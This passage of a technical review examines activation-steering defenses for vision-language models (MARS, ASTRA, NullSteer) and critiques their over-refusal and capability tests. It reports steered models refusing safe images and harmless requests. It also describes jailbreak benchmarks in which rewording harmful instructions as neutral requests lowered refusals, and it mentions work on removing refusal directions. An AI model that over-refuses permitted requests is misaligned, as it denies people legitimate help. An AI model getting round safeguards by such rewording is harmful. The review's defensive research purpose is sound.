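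- Safe margin is the average distance of safe prompts below the midpoint between the refused and answered averages, measured along d.

All three use only text. The selected layers were 26 in Gemma 3, 23 in Qwen3-VL and 25 in InternVL 3.5, so none was the layer where refusal of unsafe images peaked.

### What each step does to refusals

The table shows the percentages of safe and unsafe ViSU images that each model refused. It also includes Molmo2 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, which D'Incà and colleagues used in their main tests. The d′ values, calculated from the published rates, measure how well refusals separate unsafe images from safe ones. The values for the unsteered models are rough because a refusal rate of 0.1% is only about five images.

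| Model | Unsteered: safe / unsafe | d′ | MARS without centering: safe / unsafe | d′ | Full MARS: safe / unsafe | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.1 / 18.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 / 26.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 / 43.3 | 2.1 |
| Molmo2 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.2 | 99.2 / 97.1 | −0.5 | 7.3 / 68.1 | 1.9 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 0.5 / 11.2 | 1.4 | 63.9 / 72.8 | 0.3 | 10.3 / 70.4 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.1 / 14.2 | 2.0 | 14.8 / 97.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 / 78.5 | 2.8 |
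| Qwen3.5 | 0.1 / 22.9 | 2.3 | 5.3 / 66.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 / 51.1 | 2.5 |

Centering made a large difference in Molmo2 and InternVL 3.5. Without it, Molmo2 refused almost everything, including slightly more of the safe images than of the unsafe ones. Subtracting an average taken from blocks of color fixed most of the problem, which strongly supports the diagnosis. Eight colored images worked nearly as well as 128. In Qwen3-VL, though, centering lowered the refusal rates for both safe and unsafe images and slightly reduced d′, so it made the model less cautious without making it better at telling the two apart.

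Full MARS clearly improved discrimination (d′) compared with no steering in Molmo2, InternVL 3.5 and Qwen3-VL. In Gemma 3, d′ barely changed, so the extra refusals look mostly like a general increase in caution.

InternVL 3.5 with MARS still refused one in ten safe images. Few of these requests can be borderline, because the unsteered models refused at most 0.5% of them. With 5,000 images, the margin of error on the one-in-ten figure is less than a percentage point. If one image in a hundred were unsafe, about 94% of the steered model's refusals would be of safe images. D'Incà and colleagues did not test MARS on borderline-benign requests such as those in *MOSSBench*, where over-refusal would probably be higher.

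The MARS paper compares its method with SASA, which trains a classifier on activations using multimodal safety data. On Gemma 3, SASA refused 71.1% of the safe images. On InternVL 3.5, the paper points out that MARS's refusal rate on unsafe images was 10.2 percentage points higher than SASA's, but MARS also refused 10.3% of the safe images, compared with 4.9% for SASA. The d′ values are similar, at 1.8 for MARS and 1.9 for SASA, so the two methods differ mainly in how cautious they make that model.

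Removing the gate hardly changed refusals in any of the five models but lowered MMMU-Pro scores by 0.5 to 2.2 points. Judging by the formulas, the likely reason is that MARS without the gate pushes safe inputs away from refusal by the same distance r. The model would have answered these inputs anyway, so the push would hardly change the refusal rate but would still disturb the answer.

With steering at every layer instead of one, MMMU-Pro accuracy fell from 36.5% to 18.0% in InternVL 3.5 and from 26.5% to 17.4% in Gemma 3. Gemma 3 also refused only 0.8% of the unsafe images, far fewer than without steering, but this could again be because broken text was counted as compliance.

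Removing individual components of the layer score gave mixed results. Without separability, InternVL 3.5's refusal of safe images rose to 32.8%, so that component was useful. Removing the safe margin, which is meant to limit over-refusal, made no difference in four models and changed Molmo2's safe refusals only from 7.3% to 7.0%. Removing direction consistency led to a different layer in InternVL 3.5, where the model refused 96.3% of the unsafe images and 21.5% of the safe ones with no loss on MMMU-Pro. That is a d′ of 2.6, well above the 1.8 for the layer that MARS normally selects. Weaker steering at the other layer might have given more safety and less over-refusal, but text-only scores can't be used to determine that. D'Incà and colleagues don't report a version of MARS with a fixed strength in place of the trust region, so it's unclear what the trust region contributes.

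### Capability

MARS left accuracy on MMMU and MMMU-Pro within 0.1 points of the unsteered model for Gemma 3, Molmo2, InternVL 3.5 and Qwen3-VL. This small difference suggests that the gate stayed closed on nearly all the exam questions, so the result doesn't show that steering is harmless when it is applied.

Qwen3.5 fared much worse. MARS did not preserve its helpfulness, as accuracy fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on MMMU and from 35.6% to 24.5% on MMMU-Pro. D'Incà and colleagues describe this as "modest over-refusal", but the same model refused only 0.6% of the safe ViSU images. If refusals alone caused the drop on MMMU, and they were unrelated to difficulty, the model must have refused at least a quarter of the questions. That is possible, since charts and diagrams differ from photographs, but the steering may also have made its answers less accurate. A count of refusals on MMMU would show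 how much of the drop they caused.

The experiments also show that a capability benchmark can miss over-refusal. When steered without centering, Qwen3-VL refused 14.8% of the safe images, yet its MMMU-Pro score was 39.3%, the same as with no steering. D'Incà and colleagues didn't score the quality of the captions the steered models wrote, so a caption that was vaguer or more anxious in tone would have counted as a full success.

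### Jailbreaks and videos

HADES pairs unsafe written instructions with harmful images that contain text cues. D'Incà and colleagues found that recent models usually refuse these pairs, so they replaced the instructions with a neutral request to list in detail how to perform the activity shown. Molmo2's refusal rate fell from 89.4% to 17.2% and Qwen3-VL's from 94.7% to 62.0%, which suggests that much of the models' caution had depended on the wording of the request. With MARS, refusal rates for the neutral version ranged from 59.2% in Gemma 3 to 99.5% in Qwen3.5.

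Llama Guard, a safety classifier, also labeled the responses on HADES. Phrase matching counted 88.3% of the responses from InternVL 3.5 with MARS as refusals, but Llama Guard rated only 79.8% of all its responses safe. So at least 8.5% of the responses contained a refusal phrase that Llama Guard labeled unsafe. Some of these may be classifier errors, and others may be responses that apologized and then helped with the request.

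The video tests used Video-SafetyBench, whose jailbreak attempts pair unsafe videos with innocent-sounding requests. Although MARS computes its refusal direction entirely from text, it produced large gains in three of the four models. Refusals rose from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL, from 26.2% to 78.2% in Qwen3.5 and from 28.8% to 69.2% in Molmo2. InternVL 3.5 rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%, although it had responded well to steering on images.

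None of the videos were safe, however, so these results can't show whether MARS causes over-refusal on video. The published examples give some reason for concern. In one, the video shows a sign reading "Stop the Candidate", and the user asks how to organize an activity that demonstrates public opposition. Unsteered, Qwen3-VL gave advice on planning a lawful protest. With MARS, it opened with "I can't help with organizing illegal or harmful activities" before explaining how to plan a peaceful protest. Phrase matching counts that response as a refusal, and the benchmark therefore scores it as a success, although it looks more like a worse answer to a harmless request.

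### How far the method generalizes

MARS needs a model that already refuses harmful text, which D'Incà and colleagues list as a limitation. They tested MARS on LLaVA-1.5 13B, which refused only 33 of the 100 harmful prompts, and computed the refused average from those 33. Refusal still rose by 32.1 points on HADES and 28.1 points on unsafe ViSU images, so MARS can work with few refused examples. They also acknowledge that subtracting one average may not correct the mismatch in a highly nonlinear space, and that some over-refusal remains after centering.

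MARS uses the centered activation only to decide whether to steer and how strongly. It then adds the steering vector to the original activation, which still contains the image component. Guo and colleagues instead subtracted the displacement, after removing any part that lay along the refusal direction. Attack success generally fell as they subtracted more, even though they added no refusal vector. However, large corrections also reduced general capability. Their benign tests were all capability benchmarks, so the results don't show whether this approach causes less over-refusal than MARS.

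MARS steers inside the language model, which fits the results of *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?* (Han, Choi and Takahashi, 2026). They found that a single refusal direction had a much larger effect in the language model than in the image encoder or the network connecting the encoder to the language model. They mostly studied how to remove refusal and didn't measure over-refusal. In their one small test of inducing refusal, with 104 items on LLaVA-1.5, subtracting the image shift as Yin and colleagues did lowered attack success from 38% to 24%.

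## Steering in proportion to the harmful component: ASTRA

Unlike MARS, which pushes activations toward refusal, the earlier method ASTRA pushes them away from harmful answers. *Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) presents ASTRA as a defense for vision-language models against images altered to elicit harmful text, and reports little loss of performance on benign inputs.

They tested ASTRA on MiniGPT-4 13B, LLaVA-1.5 13B and Qwen2-VL 7B, all of which are now old. The design still matters because researchers compare later methods against it. For example, *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reuses ASTRA's way of preparing altered images, its three models and its benign tests. Any weakness in those tests therefore carries over into later comparisons.

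### Subtracting a harmful direction

ASTRA's steering vector is computed from 16 altered images. For each image, Wang and colleagues hid random subsets of tokens 96 times and fitted a linear model to estimate how much each token contributed to a harmful answer. They then compared the multimodal model's activation for the complete image with its activation when the 15 most influential tokens were hidden. The average difference, v, points toward harmful answers, so steering subtracts it.

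Fixed steering subtracts the same amount from every activation:

h′ = h − α · v/|v|

This is the plain update with its sign reversed. Wang and colleagues made the push depend on the cosine between the activation and v:

h′ = h − α · max(0, cos(h, v)) · v/|v|

Suppose v points along the first of two coordinates and α is 5. An activation of (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 with v, so the update subtracts 5 × 0.6 = 3 from the first coordinate and gives (0, 4). An activation of (−3, 4) has a cosine of −0.6, so the update leaves it unchanged. Fixed steering with a strength of 3 would also turn (3, 4) into (0, 4), but would move (−3, 4) to (−6, 4).

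MARS steers an input just past zero at full strength, whereas ASTRA barely steers it. A slightly misplaced zero point should therefore do less damage in ASTRA.

### Centering on ordinary images

The cosine is only useful if it differs between harmful and benign inputs. Wang and colleagues noticed that activations can cluster far from the origin, in which case they all form similar angles with v. To correct for this, they asked each model what 21 ordinary photographs were about and averaged the activations of the tokens it generated. The final update measures the cosine from this average, h₀:

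h′ = h − α · |h| · max(0, cos(h − h₀, v)) · v/|v|

In the invented example below, v again points along the first coordinate and h₀ is (8.4, 11.2).

| Input | Activation | Cosine before centering | Cosine after centering | Push at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image | (9.0, 12.0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 9.0 |
| Ordinary photograph A | (8.5, 12.2) | 0.57 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary photograph B | (7.8, 12.0) | 0.54 | −0.60 | 0 |

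Before centering, the three cosines are so close that the rule would steer all three inputs by nearly the same amount. After centering, it steers the altered image six times as strongly as photograph A and does not steer photograph B.

Photograph A shows that the gate sometimes opens on benign inputs. If ordinary activations are spread evenly around their average, about half of them will have a positive cosine and be steered to some degree. How much this matters depends on the size of those cosines, which Wang and colleagues don't report.

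The push can also be much larger than the harmful component that triggers it. The altered image in the table is only 0.6 further along v than the average, but a strength of 1 subtracts 9. In general, the push is α|h|/|h − h₀| times the activation's excess over the average along v. Wang and colleagues used strengths α from 5 to 15. If an activation is longer than its distance from the average, as the clustering suggests, ASTRA pushes it at least five times as far as needed to return it to the average along v, which reverses the harmful component rather than just removing it.

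High strengths also turn small cosines into large pushes. The ASTRA experiments used a strength of 7 for Qwen2-VL and for some of the MiniGPT-4 tests. At that strength, a cosine of 0.11 gives a push about 0.8 times as long as the activation itself. In a separate experiment with fixed steering, pushes of that size at some layers changed the meaning of MiniGPT-4's output.

Centering helped the defense. Attack success rates on Qwen2-VL ranged from 25% to 73% without it, depending on how heavily the images had been altered, and from 5% to 18% with it. But the published formula without centering also lacks the factor |h|, so the two versions may have differed in the strength of the steering as well as the zero point. Wang and colleagues give no benign scores for the version without centering, so its effect on helpfulness is unknown.

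Replacing v with a random vector barely reduced attack success. However, a random vector usually has a cosine near zero with any activation, so the rule would hardly push at all. The experiment therefore doesn't test how much damage an equally large random push would do.

### Fixed and proportional steering compared

The best evidence for the proportional rule is an experiment that used the same harmful direction for both fixed and proportional steering. Wang and colleagues steered MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL at a range of strengths, and at each strength they measured the toxicity of responses to mildly altered images and the score on benign MM-Vet questions. Fixed steering defended the models well but lowered their MM-Vet scores. Proportional steering balanced defense with MM-Vet performance.

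Since the vector was the same, the difference must come from the rule for applying it. This supports the idea that steering strength should depend on the input. However, the same α doesn't change activations by the same amount under both rules, because fixed steering subtracts α itself, while proportional steering first multiplies it by the cosine and the activation's length. A fair comparison would use MM-Vet scores at settings that reduce toxicity equally.

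The experiment left out LLaVA-1.5, which needed the highest strengths and had the largest MM-Vet loss in the main results. It also didn't measure over-refusal.

### Results on benign requests

ASTRA was an effective defense in the main tests. On the most heavily altered images, it reduced attack success from 53.6% to 9.1% in MiniGPT-4, from 53.6% to 12.4% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 76.4% to 15.5% in Qwen2-VL. The table shows the benign scores, with the unsteered model first in each pair. The XSTest score is the percentage of safe prompts that the model answered.

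| Model | MM-Vet: unsteered / ASTRA | MMBench: unsteered / ASTRA | XSTest: unsteered / ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 19.40 / 20.62 | 35.90 / 35.82 | 87.6 / 87.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 32.62 / 30.55 | 72.94 / 73.23 | 98.0 / 98.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 49.13 / 48.66 | 78.00 / 78.69 | 73.6 / 74.0 |

Wang and colleagues chose the steering strengths on separate validation questions, which is good practice. But they built a different vector for each of two kinds of attack and four levels of alteration, and they don't say which vector produced each model's single benign score.

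#### Over-refusal

The XSTest results show no sign of over-refusal. Qwen2-VL's gain of 0.4 points is one prompt out of 250, LLaVA-1.5's gain is two prompts, and MiniGPT-4's total didn't change. The margin of error on Qwen2-VL's score alone is about 5 points, so its gain is too small to be meaningful. Wang and colleagues don't report how many individual prompts switched, so a paired comparison isn't possible.

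XSTest is also a poor match for ASTRA because its prompts contain no images, while ASTRA's harmful direction comes from image tokens and its center from answers about photographs. Text-only activations could lie on the side of the center where ASTRA doesn't steer, in which case the test would show only that ASTRA does nothing to text. They could also lie on the side where it does steer, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which.

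None of the benign tests targeted borderline-benign images, such as a photograph of a toy gun. ASTRA might handle these well, because its vector may mostly capture traces of deliberate alteration, which an ordinary photograph lacks. But the vector also reduced attack success on harmful images made in other ways, so it probably captures something broader. Testing ASTRA on a set of requests like *MOSSBench*, with its harmful counterparts, would show whether the vector also captures alarming but innocent content.

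#### Answers that miss the question

Wang and colleagues counted XSTest refusals by phrase matching, which may miss ASTRA's most likely way of failing, because subtracting a harmful direction doesn't necessarily produce a refusal. In one published example, a user asks LLaVA-1.5 for a plan to manipulate stock prices, and the steered model describes a lizard on a branch. In another, the steered MiniGPT-4 responds to a harmful request by saying that the image isn't showing up and that it doesn't understand the question. Such responses are acceptable for harmful requests, but if a steered model responded to a safe prompt this way, phrase matching would count the response as compliance.

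Yin and colleagues found that this kind of error can be large. When they rescored their own experiments on harmful requests with an LLM judge, its labels matched the phrase list's only 43% of the time. Without a defense, refusal rates were 81% to 95% under the judge and 11% to 32% under the list, because the judge also counted soft refusals and deflections. The gap may be smaller on safe prompts, where models have less reason to deflect.

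MM-Vet's reference answers make it better at detecting irrelevant responses. But all its questions are about images, so a model that drifts into describing the image instead of answering may still mention the right fact. The same drift would make a response less helpful for a request such as "write a birthday message for the person in this photo".

#### Capability

Wang and colleagues used 100 of MM-Vet's 218 questions. LLaVA-1.5's score fell by 2.07 points, or about 6% of its original score, which is roughly the effect of two answers going from fully right to fully wrong. If one answer in ten had changed by half a mark in either direction, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3 points. The drop could then be due to chance, but the true loss could also be as large as 5 points. "Little loss" describes the scores reasonably well, but 100 questions are too few to establish it.

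The MMBench scores vary less, but they come from only 200 questions, so each has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points. Accuracy on 200 questions should move in steps of half a point, so scores such as 72.94 and 73.23 must involve some averaging or weighting that Wang and colleagues don't explain.

MMBench may also be insensitive to ASTRA because the method steers only the tokens that the model generates, not the input tokens. Taken literally, this means that the first token of the answer is unsteered, because the model computes it from the last input token. If a model begins its answer with the letter of an option, ASTRA can't change that letter. ASTRA steers many more tokens in longer answers, which makes the open-ended MM-Vet score more informative despite the smaller sample.

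These tests suggest that ASTRA probably doesn't greatly reduce performance on ordinary image questions for the three models, at least as Wang and colleagues ran them. The tests don't show that ASTRA avoids over-refusal when an image looks risky.

### The comparison with refusal vectors

Wang and colleagues also argue that ordinary refusal vectors are a worse choice because they raise refusal rates on all inputs, which makes the model less useful. For this they cite Arditi and colleagues, who studied text-only models. Wang and colleagues tested a refusal vector themselves, but only as a defense against attacks. It reduced attack success on the most heavily altered images to 16.4% in MiniGPT-4, 19.1% in LLaVA-1.5 and 52.7% in Qwen2-VL, and ASTRA was the stronger defense in all three. On benign inputs, they compared ASTRA only with the unsteered model, so they didn't measure whether refusal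 vectors made these models refuse more benign requests.

The claim is probably right in general. When D'Incà and colleagues steered Molmo2 without centering, it refused nearly every safe image, which shows that a refusal direction can cause severe over-refusal in a vision-language model. *PatchBench* (2026) also reports noticeably worse performance on benign prompts when a refusal vector is applied to every input, even at a strength chosen partly to limit the loss of response quality. The evidence doesn't show how large ASTRA's advantage is at equal attack success rates.

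### A rival team's results

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization*, report much larger losses from ASTRA. They used it as a baseline for their own competing method, with the same three models and layers. On MM-Vet, ASTRA lowered MiniGPT-4's score from 32.58 to 17.70 and LLaVA-1.5's from 28.60 to 14.90. Both models lost nearly half of their score, whereas Wang and colleagues had found a gain of about 1 point and a loss of 2.

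These figures are hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues' MM-Vet scores for Qwen2-VL, 49.13 unsteered and 48.66 with ASTRA, match the original ones to two decimal places, so they probably copied them rather than rerunning the test. Their unsteered MiniGPT-4 scored 32.58, far above the 19.40 that Wang and colleagues found, which suggests a different set of questions, a different grader or different settings. They also stood to benefit from a weak baseline, though that doesn't mean they weakened it deliberately.

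On MME, another benchmark of visual perception and reasoning, Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL's score fell from 1,630 to 685 with ASTRA, although its MM-Vet score hardly changed. The size of the drop is surprising because MME asks yes-or-no questions, and a method that steers only generated tokens should have little effect on a one-word answer. It suggests that their version of ASTRA also steered the input or differed from the original in some other way.

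Even so, their results are a reason not to rely on the original scores alone. ASTRA's steering strengths are high enough that changing the vector, the center or the steered tokens could turn a mild intervention into a damaging one. Wang and colleagues have released their code, so another team could run it on all 218 MM-Vet questions and report how many answers improved and how many got worse.

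## Leaving benign activations unchanged: NullSteer

ASTRA can still steer many ordinary inputs a little. Zhu and colleagues designed NullSteer, which they presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, to leave benign inputs unchanged. It computes each steering change with a matrix that gives exactly zero for a sample of benign activations. Most benign requests lie outside that sample, though, and the published tests are too weak to show how NullSteer affects them.

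Sheng, Shen and colleagues introduced the idea for text-only models in *AlphaSteer*, a June 2025 preprint that later appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR. Plain steering adds the same vector to every activation, whereas AlphaSteer computes a separate vector from each one. It tries to keep this vector close to zero for benign inputs with a null-space constraint. For malicious inputs, it uses linear regression to learn a vector that should equal a refusal direction. NullSteer applies both steps to vision-language models and adds a term based on ASTRA's harmful directions.

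### The projection

Suppose the columns of a matrix H are the activations of some benign inputs. The span of H contains every vector that scaling and adding those columns can produce. The null space here contains every vector at right angles to every column of H. A projection matrix P keeps the part of an activation that lies in the null space and discards the rest, so PH = 0.

NullSteer's update is

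h′ = h + λΔPh

This section follows the paper in writing the steering strength as λ instead of α. P first removes the part of the activation h that it shares with the benign samples. The matrix Δ, learned from malicious inputs, then turns the remainder into a steering vector. If h is one of the benign samples, the remainder is zero, so the steering vector is zero for any Δ and λ.

In three dimensions, benign samples at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) give P = diag(0, 0, 1), which keeps the third coordinate and sets the other two to zero. Suppose Δ maps each unit of the third coordinate to a shift of (0, 0.5, 0).

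| Input | Activation h | Ph | h′ at λ = 1 | h′ at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First benign sample | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Second benign sample | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Unseen benign input A | (0.7, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0.6, 0) | (0.7, 0.6, 0) |
| Unseen benign input B | (0.8, 0.1, 0.3) | (0, 0, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.25, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.85, 0.3) |
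| Malicious input | (0.5, 0.1, 1.0) | (0, 0, 1.0) | (0.5, 0.6, 1.0) | (0.5, 2.6, 1.0) |

NullSteer leaves both samples unchanged, as well as input A, which is a mixture of them. Input B is just as benign, but it has a third coordinate that neither sample had, so NullSteer moves it 30% as far as it moves the malicious input.

The pushes in this example run along the second coordinate, which is the direction of a benign sample. The formula allows this because P is applied before Δ, so P limits which parts of an activation can trigger a push but not the push's direction. Zhu and colleagues say their method restricts steering to directions orthogonal to benign activations, but that would require another projection after Δ. Without one, a benign input that triggers a push can move directly toward refusal.

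### Benign inputs outside the span

The abstract claims "zero perturbation within the benign subspace", which is correct if the subspace means the span of the samples. The introduction makes the broader claim that the update vanishes for benign prompts, but the mathematics doesn't support this for prompts outside the span. P can only measure whether a request's activation resembles a combination of the ones in H, not whether the request is harmful.

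Borderline-benign requests are probably the most exposed to over-refusal. If H comes from ordinary photographs with ordinary questions, a picture of a toy gun is likely to have components that H lacks, and it may share some of them with pictures of real guns. Δ learns to turn those shared components into refusal. NullSteer also has no threshold below which it leaves an input alone, so even a slight resemblance shifts the activations slightly, which may be enough to make the model refuse a borderline request.

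One remedy is to add borderline requests to H, but each direction this adds to the benign span can no longer trigger a push on harmful requests. If input B joins the two benign samples in the example, the three span the whole space, P becomes zero, and NullSteer can no longer steer anything, including the malicious input. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so a few extra samples wouldn't span the whole space, but a harmful activation that lies inside the span would still get no push.

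Zhu and colleagues define H with one activation per benign input but say that the update applies to each activation during inference. If that means every token's activation, the guarantee covers only one token position in each sampled input. Steering could then change the answer even to a request used to build P, because the tokens the model generates have their own activations, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

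### How many benign samples

Zhu and colleagues varied the number of benign activations, N_b, and measured MM-Vet and MMBench scores for MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5. The scores dropped slightly when N_b was small, then rose as it grew and leveled off once it reached about 8. If NullSteer left every benign input unchanged, N_b would not affect the scores, so the drop suggests that NullSteer changed the activations of benchmark questions outside the span.

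It's less clear what the 8 refers to, because the discussion of the result gives no unit. N_b is defined elsewhere as a number of activations, but eight activations would be very few. They could span at most 8 of the 5,120 dimensions of LLaVA-1.5 13B's activations, and P would leave at least 5,112 untouched.

The derivation seems to assume a much larger sample than 8 activations. Zhu and colleagues compute P from HHᵀ, where ᵀ marks the transpose, because HHᵀ has the same null space as H and is smaller when there are far more activations than dimensions. With 8 activations, HHᵀ would be 640 times larger than H. The shortcut would make sense if the unit were thousands, but 8,000 activations could easily span all 5,120 dimensions and leave no exact null space. The method therefore also includes directions with near-zero eigenvalues, in which the benign samples extend only slightly. P then maps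 the benign samples close to zero instead of exactly to zero, so steering still moves them a little. AlphaSteer describes the result more carefully, as a *nearly* zero vector.

So the guarantee is either exact for a tiny span or approximate for a large one. The setup lists 55 clean images from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, as starting material for the attacks, but doesn't specify whether H also came from them.

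A small sample could still work reasonably well. If activations share a large common component, as they seemed to in the ASTRA experiments, even one benign sample would put most of that component into the span, and P would remove it from every later input, much as centering does. That might explain why the gains leveled off so early. But the common component carries the least information about a particular request. A handful of samples can't cover the rest of the activation, which distinguishes a kitchen knife from a birthday cake.

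The other possible reason for the plateau is that MM-Vet and MMBench can't detect the remaining movement. Zhu and colleagues describe the loss at small N_b as minor, even though P removes very little there and the method is close to having no null-space constraint. If the scores barely fell even then, these benchmarks may not be sensitive enough to show what the constraint achieves.

### The learned map and its formulas

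The size of the push on an unseen benign input depends on Δ, and the published formulas for Δ don't match its description. Zhu and colleagues learn it from 96 malicious samples. If the columns of M are their activations and X = PM is what remains after projection, Δ minimizes

|ΔX − R|² + α|ΔP|² + β|ΔX − V|²

The columns of R are activations recorded while the model refuses, so the first term makes the push resemble refusal. The second term keeps the map small, and α is its weight here, not a steering strength. Each column of V is the harmful direction for one malicious input, computed as in ASTRA.

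Zhu and colleagues say that the third term suppresses harmful directions, but as printed it does the reverse. A squared distance is smallest when the two things coincide, so minimizing |ΔX − V|² pulls the push toward V. If Δ could fit every sample perfectly and α were zero, the best push would be

(R + βV)/(1 + β)

which is a weighted average of refusal and harm. Penalizing |ΔX + V|² would give R − βV on top instead. The sign can't be a slip in a single line, because the published solution also contains R + βV.

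The results suggest that something else happened in practice. In an experiment on MiniGPT-4 that removed one term at a time, the version without the refusal term had an attack success rate of 8.57%, hardly worse than the 8.36% for the version without the harmful term. A map trained only to reproduce harmful directions shouldn't defend a model that well. The code may define V with the opposite sign, or a large enough push in almost any direction may break the attack. The second explanation would be worse for any benign inputs that also get pushed. Oddly, the undefended model has an attack success rate of 34.55% in this experiment but 53.64% in the main results, for what should be the same attack.

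The published solution also doesn't follow from the printed objective. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = (R + βV)Xᵀ [(1 + β)XXᵀ + αP]⁺

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a form of matrix inverse that also works when some directions are missing. In the notation of the paper, with H_m for the malicious activations, the bracket is (1 + β)PH_mH_mᵀPᵀ + αPPᵀ. The paper and its supplement instead have

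XXᵀ + (α + β)P

The supplement derives the published formula by merging R and V into a single target, R + βV, and treating β as additional smoothing. The result can differ a lot from the solution to the stated objective. When α and β both equal 1, the published formula steers almost twice as strongly as the objective calls for along a direction where XXᵀ is 100, meaning that the malicious samples extend far along it. Where XXᵀ is only 0.1, it steers a little more than half as strongly as it should. Changing λ can't correct both errors.

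The target R may also be too large. AlphaSteer's target is a refusal direction, which is a difference between activations, but Zhu and colleagues describe the columns of R as whole activations. Adding a whole activation to another one, several times over at high λ, would be a drastic change. They may have meant differences between activations.

None of this affects the guarantee for the benign samples, since any matrix multiplied by zero is zero. But it matters for every other benign input, and anyone implementing NullSteer from the paper will have to guess which version produced the results.

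### Benign scores

NullSteer defended the models about as well as ASTRA or slightly better. On the most heavily altered images, its attack success rates were 7.3% in MiniGPT-4, 10.3% in LLaVA-1.5 and 13.3% in Qwen2-VL, each about 2 points below ASTRA's, or roughly two of the 110 test prompts. In the supplement's 30 comparisons on other attacks, NullSteer's rate was lower in 26, the same in three and higher in one. The supplement adds no benign tests, so the scores below are the only evidence for the claim about helpfulness.

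| Model | MM-Vet: unsteered / NullSteer | MMBench: unsteered / NullSteer | XSTest: unsteered / NullSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 19.40 / 21.05 | 35.90 / 36.25 | 87.6 / 87.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 32.62 / 31.20 | 72.94 / 73.56 | 98.0 / 98.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 49.13 / 49.02 | 78.00 / 78.82 | 73.6 / 74.5 |

With NullSteer, MiniGPT-4's score on MM-Vet rose, but LLaVA-1.5's fell by 1.42 points and Qwen2-VL's by 0.11, although Zhu and colleagues point to MiniGPT-4's gain and say that the other two models show similar trends. LLaVA-1.5 lost about 4% of its original score, a little less than it lost with ASTRA.

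None of these changes is large enough to mean much, in either direction, and the comparison behind them is doubtful. All 18 scores that Zhu and colleagues give for the unsteered models and for ASTRA match the original ASTRA results to the last digit. They ran MiniGPT-4 at a temperature of 1.0, which makes its answers vary from run to run, so fresh runs would almost certainly have given slightly different numbers. They must have reused the old scores, which means the table compares steered models from one study with unsteered models from another, possibly graded by a different version of GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues also don't say whether they used the same 100 MM-Vet questions as the ASTRA study.

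The XSTest scores are also puzzling because two of them don't correspond to a whole number of prompts. With 250 safe prompts, each prompt is worth 0.4 points. LLaVA-1.5's 98.8% is 247 prompts, but MiniGPT-4's 87.8% would be 219.5 and Qwen2-VL's 74.5% would be 186.25. Averaging over several runs, giving half credit for partial refusals or using a different set of prompts could produce such numbers, but none of these explanations appears in the supplement. The gains over the unsteered models amount to about 0.5, 2 and 2.25 prompts.

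Still, the XSTest result is mildly reassuring. Its prompts are borderline and have no images, while Zhu and colleagues define the benign set as image–text pairs, so many of the prompts probably lie outside the span. Qwen2-VL already refused about a quarter of them, so many were near the refusal threshold, yet NullSteer didn't noticeably raise its refusals. NullSteer must have shifted their activations only slightly, or in ways that had little effect on refusal. The result doesn't carry over to alarming but innocent images, which Zhu and colleagues didn't test and which resemble the malicious training inputs more closely than text does.

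The paper also uses perplexity as a sign of coherent text. NullSteer has the lowest perplexity in four of nine comparisons and the unsteered model has the lowest in the other five, although the paper reports that NullSteer's is consistently the lowest. All nine comparisons use adversarial inputs, where even a short stock refusal would have low perplexity. For benign inputs, the paper plots activations before and after steering and finds that the two clusters closely overlap. Reducing thousands of dimensions to two can easily hide a shift, and overlapping clusters don't show that each point stayed where it was.

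Zhu and colleagues could test this more directly, with little effort, by running the benign questions with and without NullSteer and reporting the share of answers that differ. If decoding is deterministic, a model whose activations don't change gives the same answer, word for word. By that standard, MiniGPT-4's gain on MM-Vet departs from the guarantee just as LLaVA-1.5's loss does, unless the gain is due to chance or a change of grader.

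### Steering strength

Varying the steering strength λ comes close to testing the theory. For any input inside the span, λ multiplies zero, so benign scores should stay constant as λ increases. For inputs outside the span, the push grows in proportion to λ, as for input B in the example. Zhu and colleagues varied λ for MiniGPT-4 and report that its MM-Vet score stayed stable at every setting while toxicity and attack success fell markedly.

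That is what the theory predicts, and it's the best evidence in the paper that NullSteer affects ordinary image questions very little. But it comes from the weakest of the three models, which scored about 20 out of 100 on MM-Vet to begin with and generated answers at a high temperature. The sweep didn't include XSTest or LLaVA-1.5, the model with the largest loss in the main results.

Zhu and colleagues also say that an intermediate strength of about 5 gave the best balance between safety and utility. Either the defense stopped improving beyond 5 or the benign scores were not quite as stable as they say, because otherwise the highest strength would have been best.

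Zhu and colleagues removed parts of the objective for Δ but never removed P, the null-space projection, so the benign scores can't show that the projection protected anything. A mild enough map might have left those scores unchanged without it. Like the ASTRA experiments, theirs include a plain refusal vector but no benign scores for it.

### Other tests of AlphaSteer

No independent test of NullSteer's helpfulness was available for this report to settle these questions, but other teams have tested AlphaSteer, whose guarantee has the same form.

 

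*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) compares AlphaSteer with a method that scales the push using a single gate per token. In three text models, AlphaSteer had the worse tradeoff with MMLU accuracy, and the loss was largest in Qwen 2.5 7B. MMLU questions are ordinary exam questions, so a large loss there would mean that the supposedly near-zero push was not near zero for many benign inputs. However, a competing team ran the comparison using its own implementation of AlphaSteer, so the poor result could reflect bad tuning of just one estimation step (the projection, the refusal vector or the regression).

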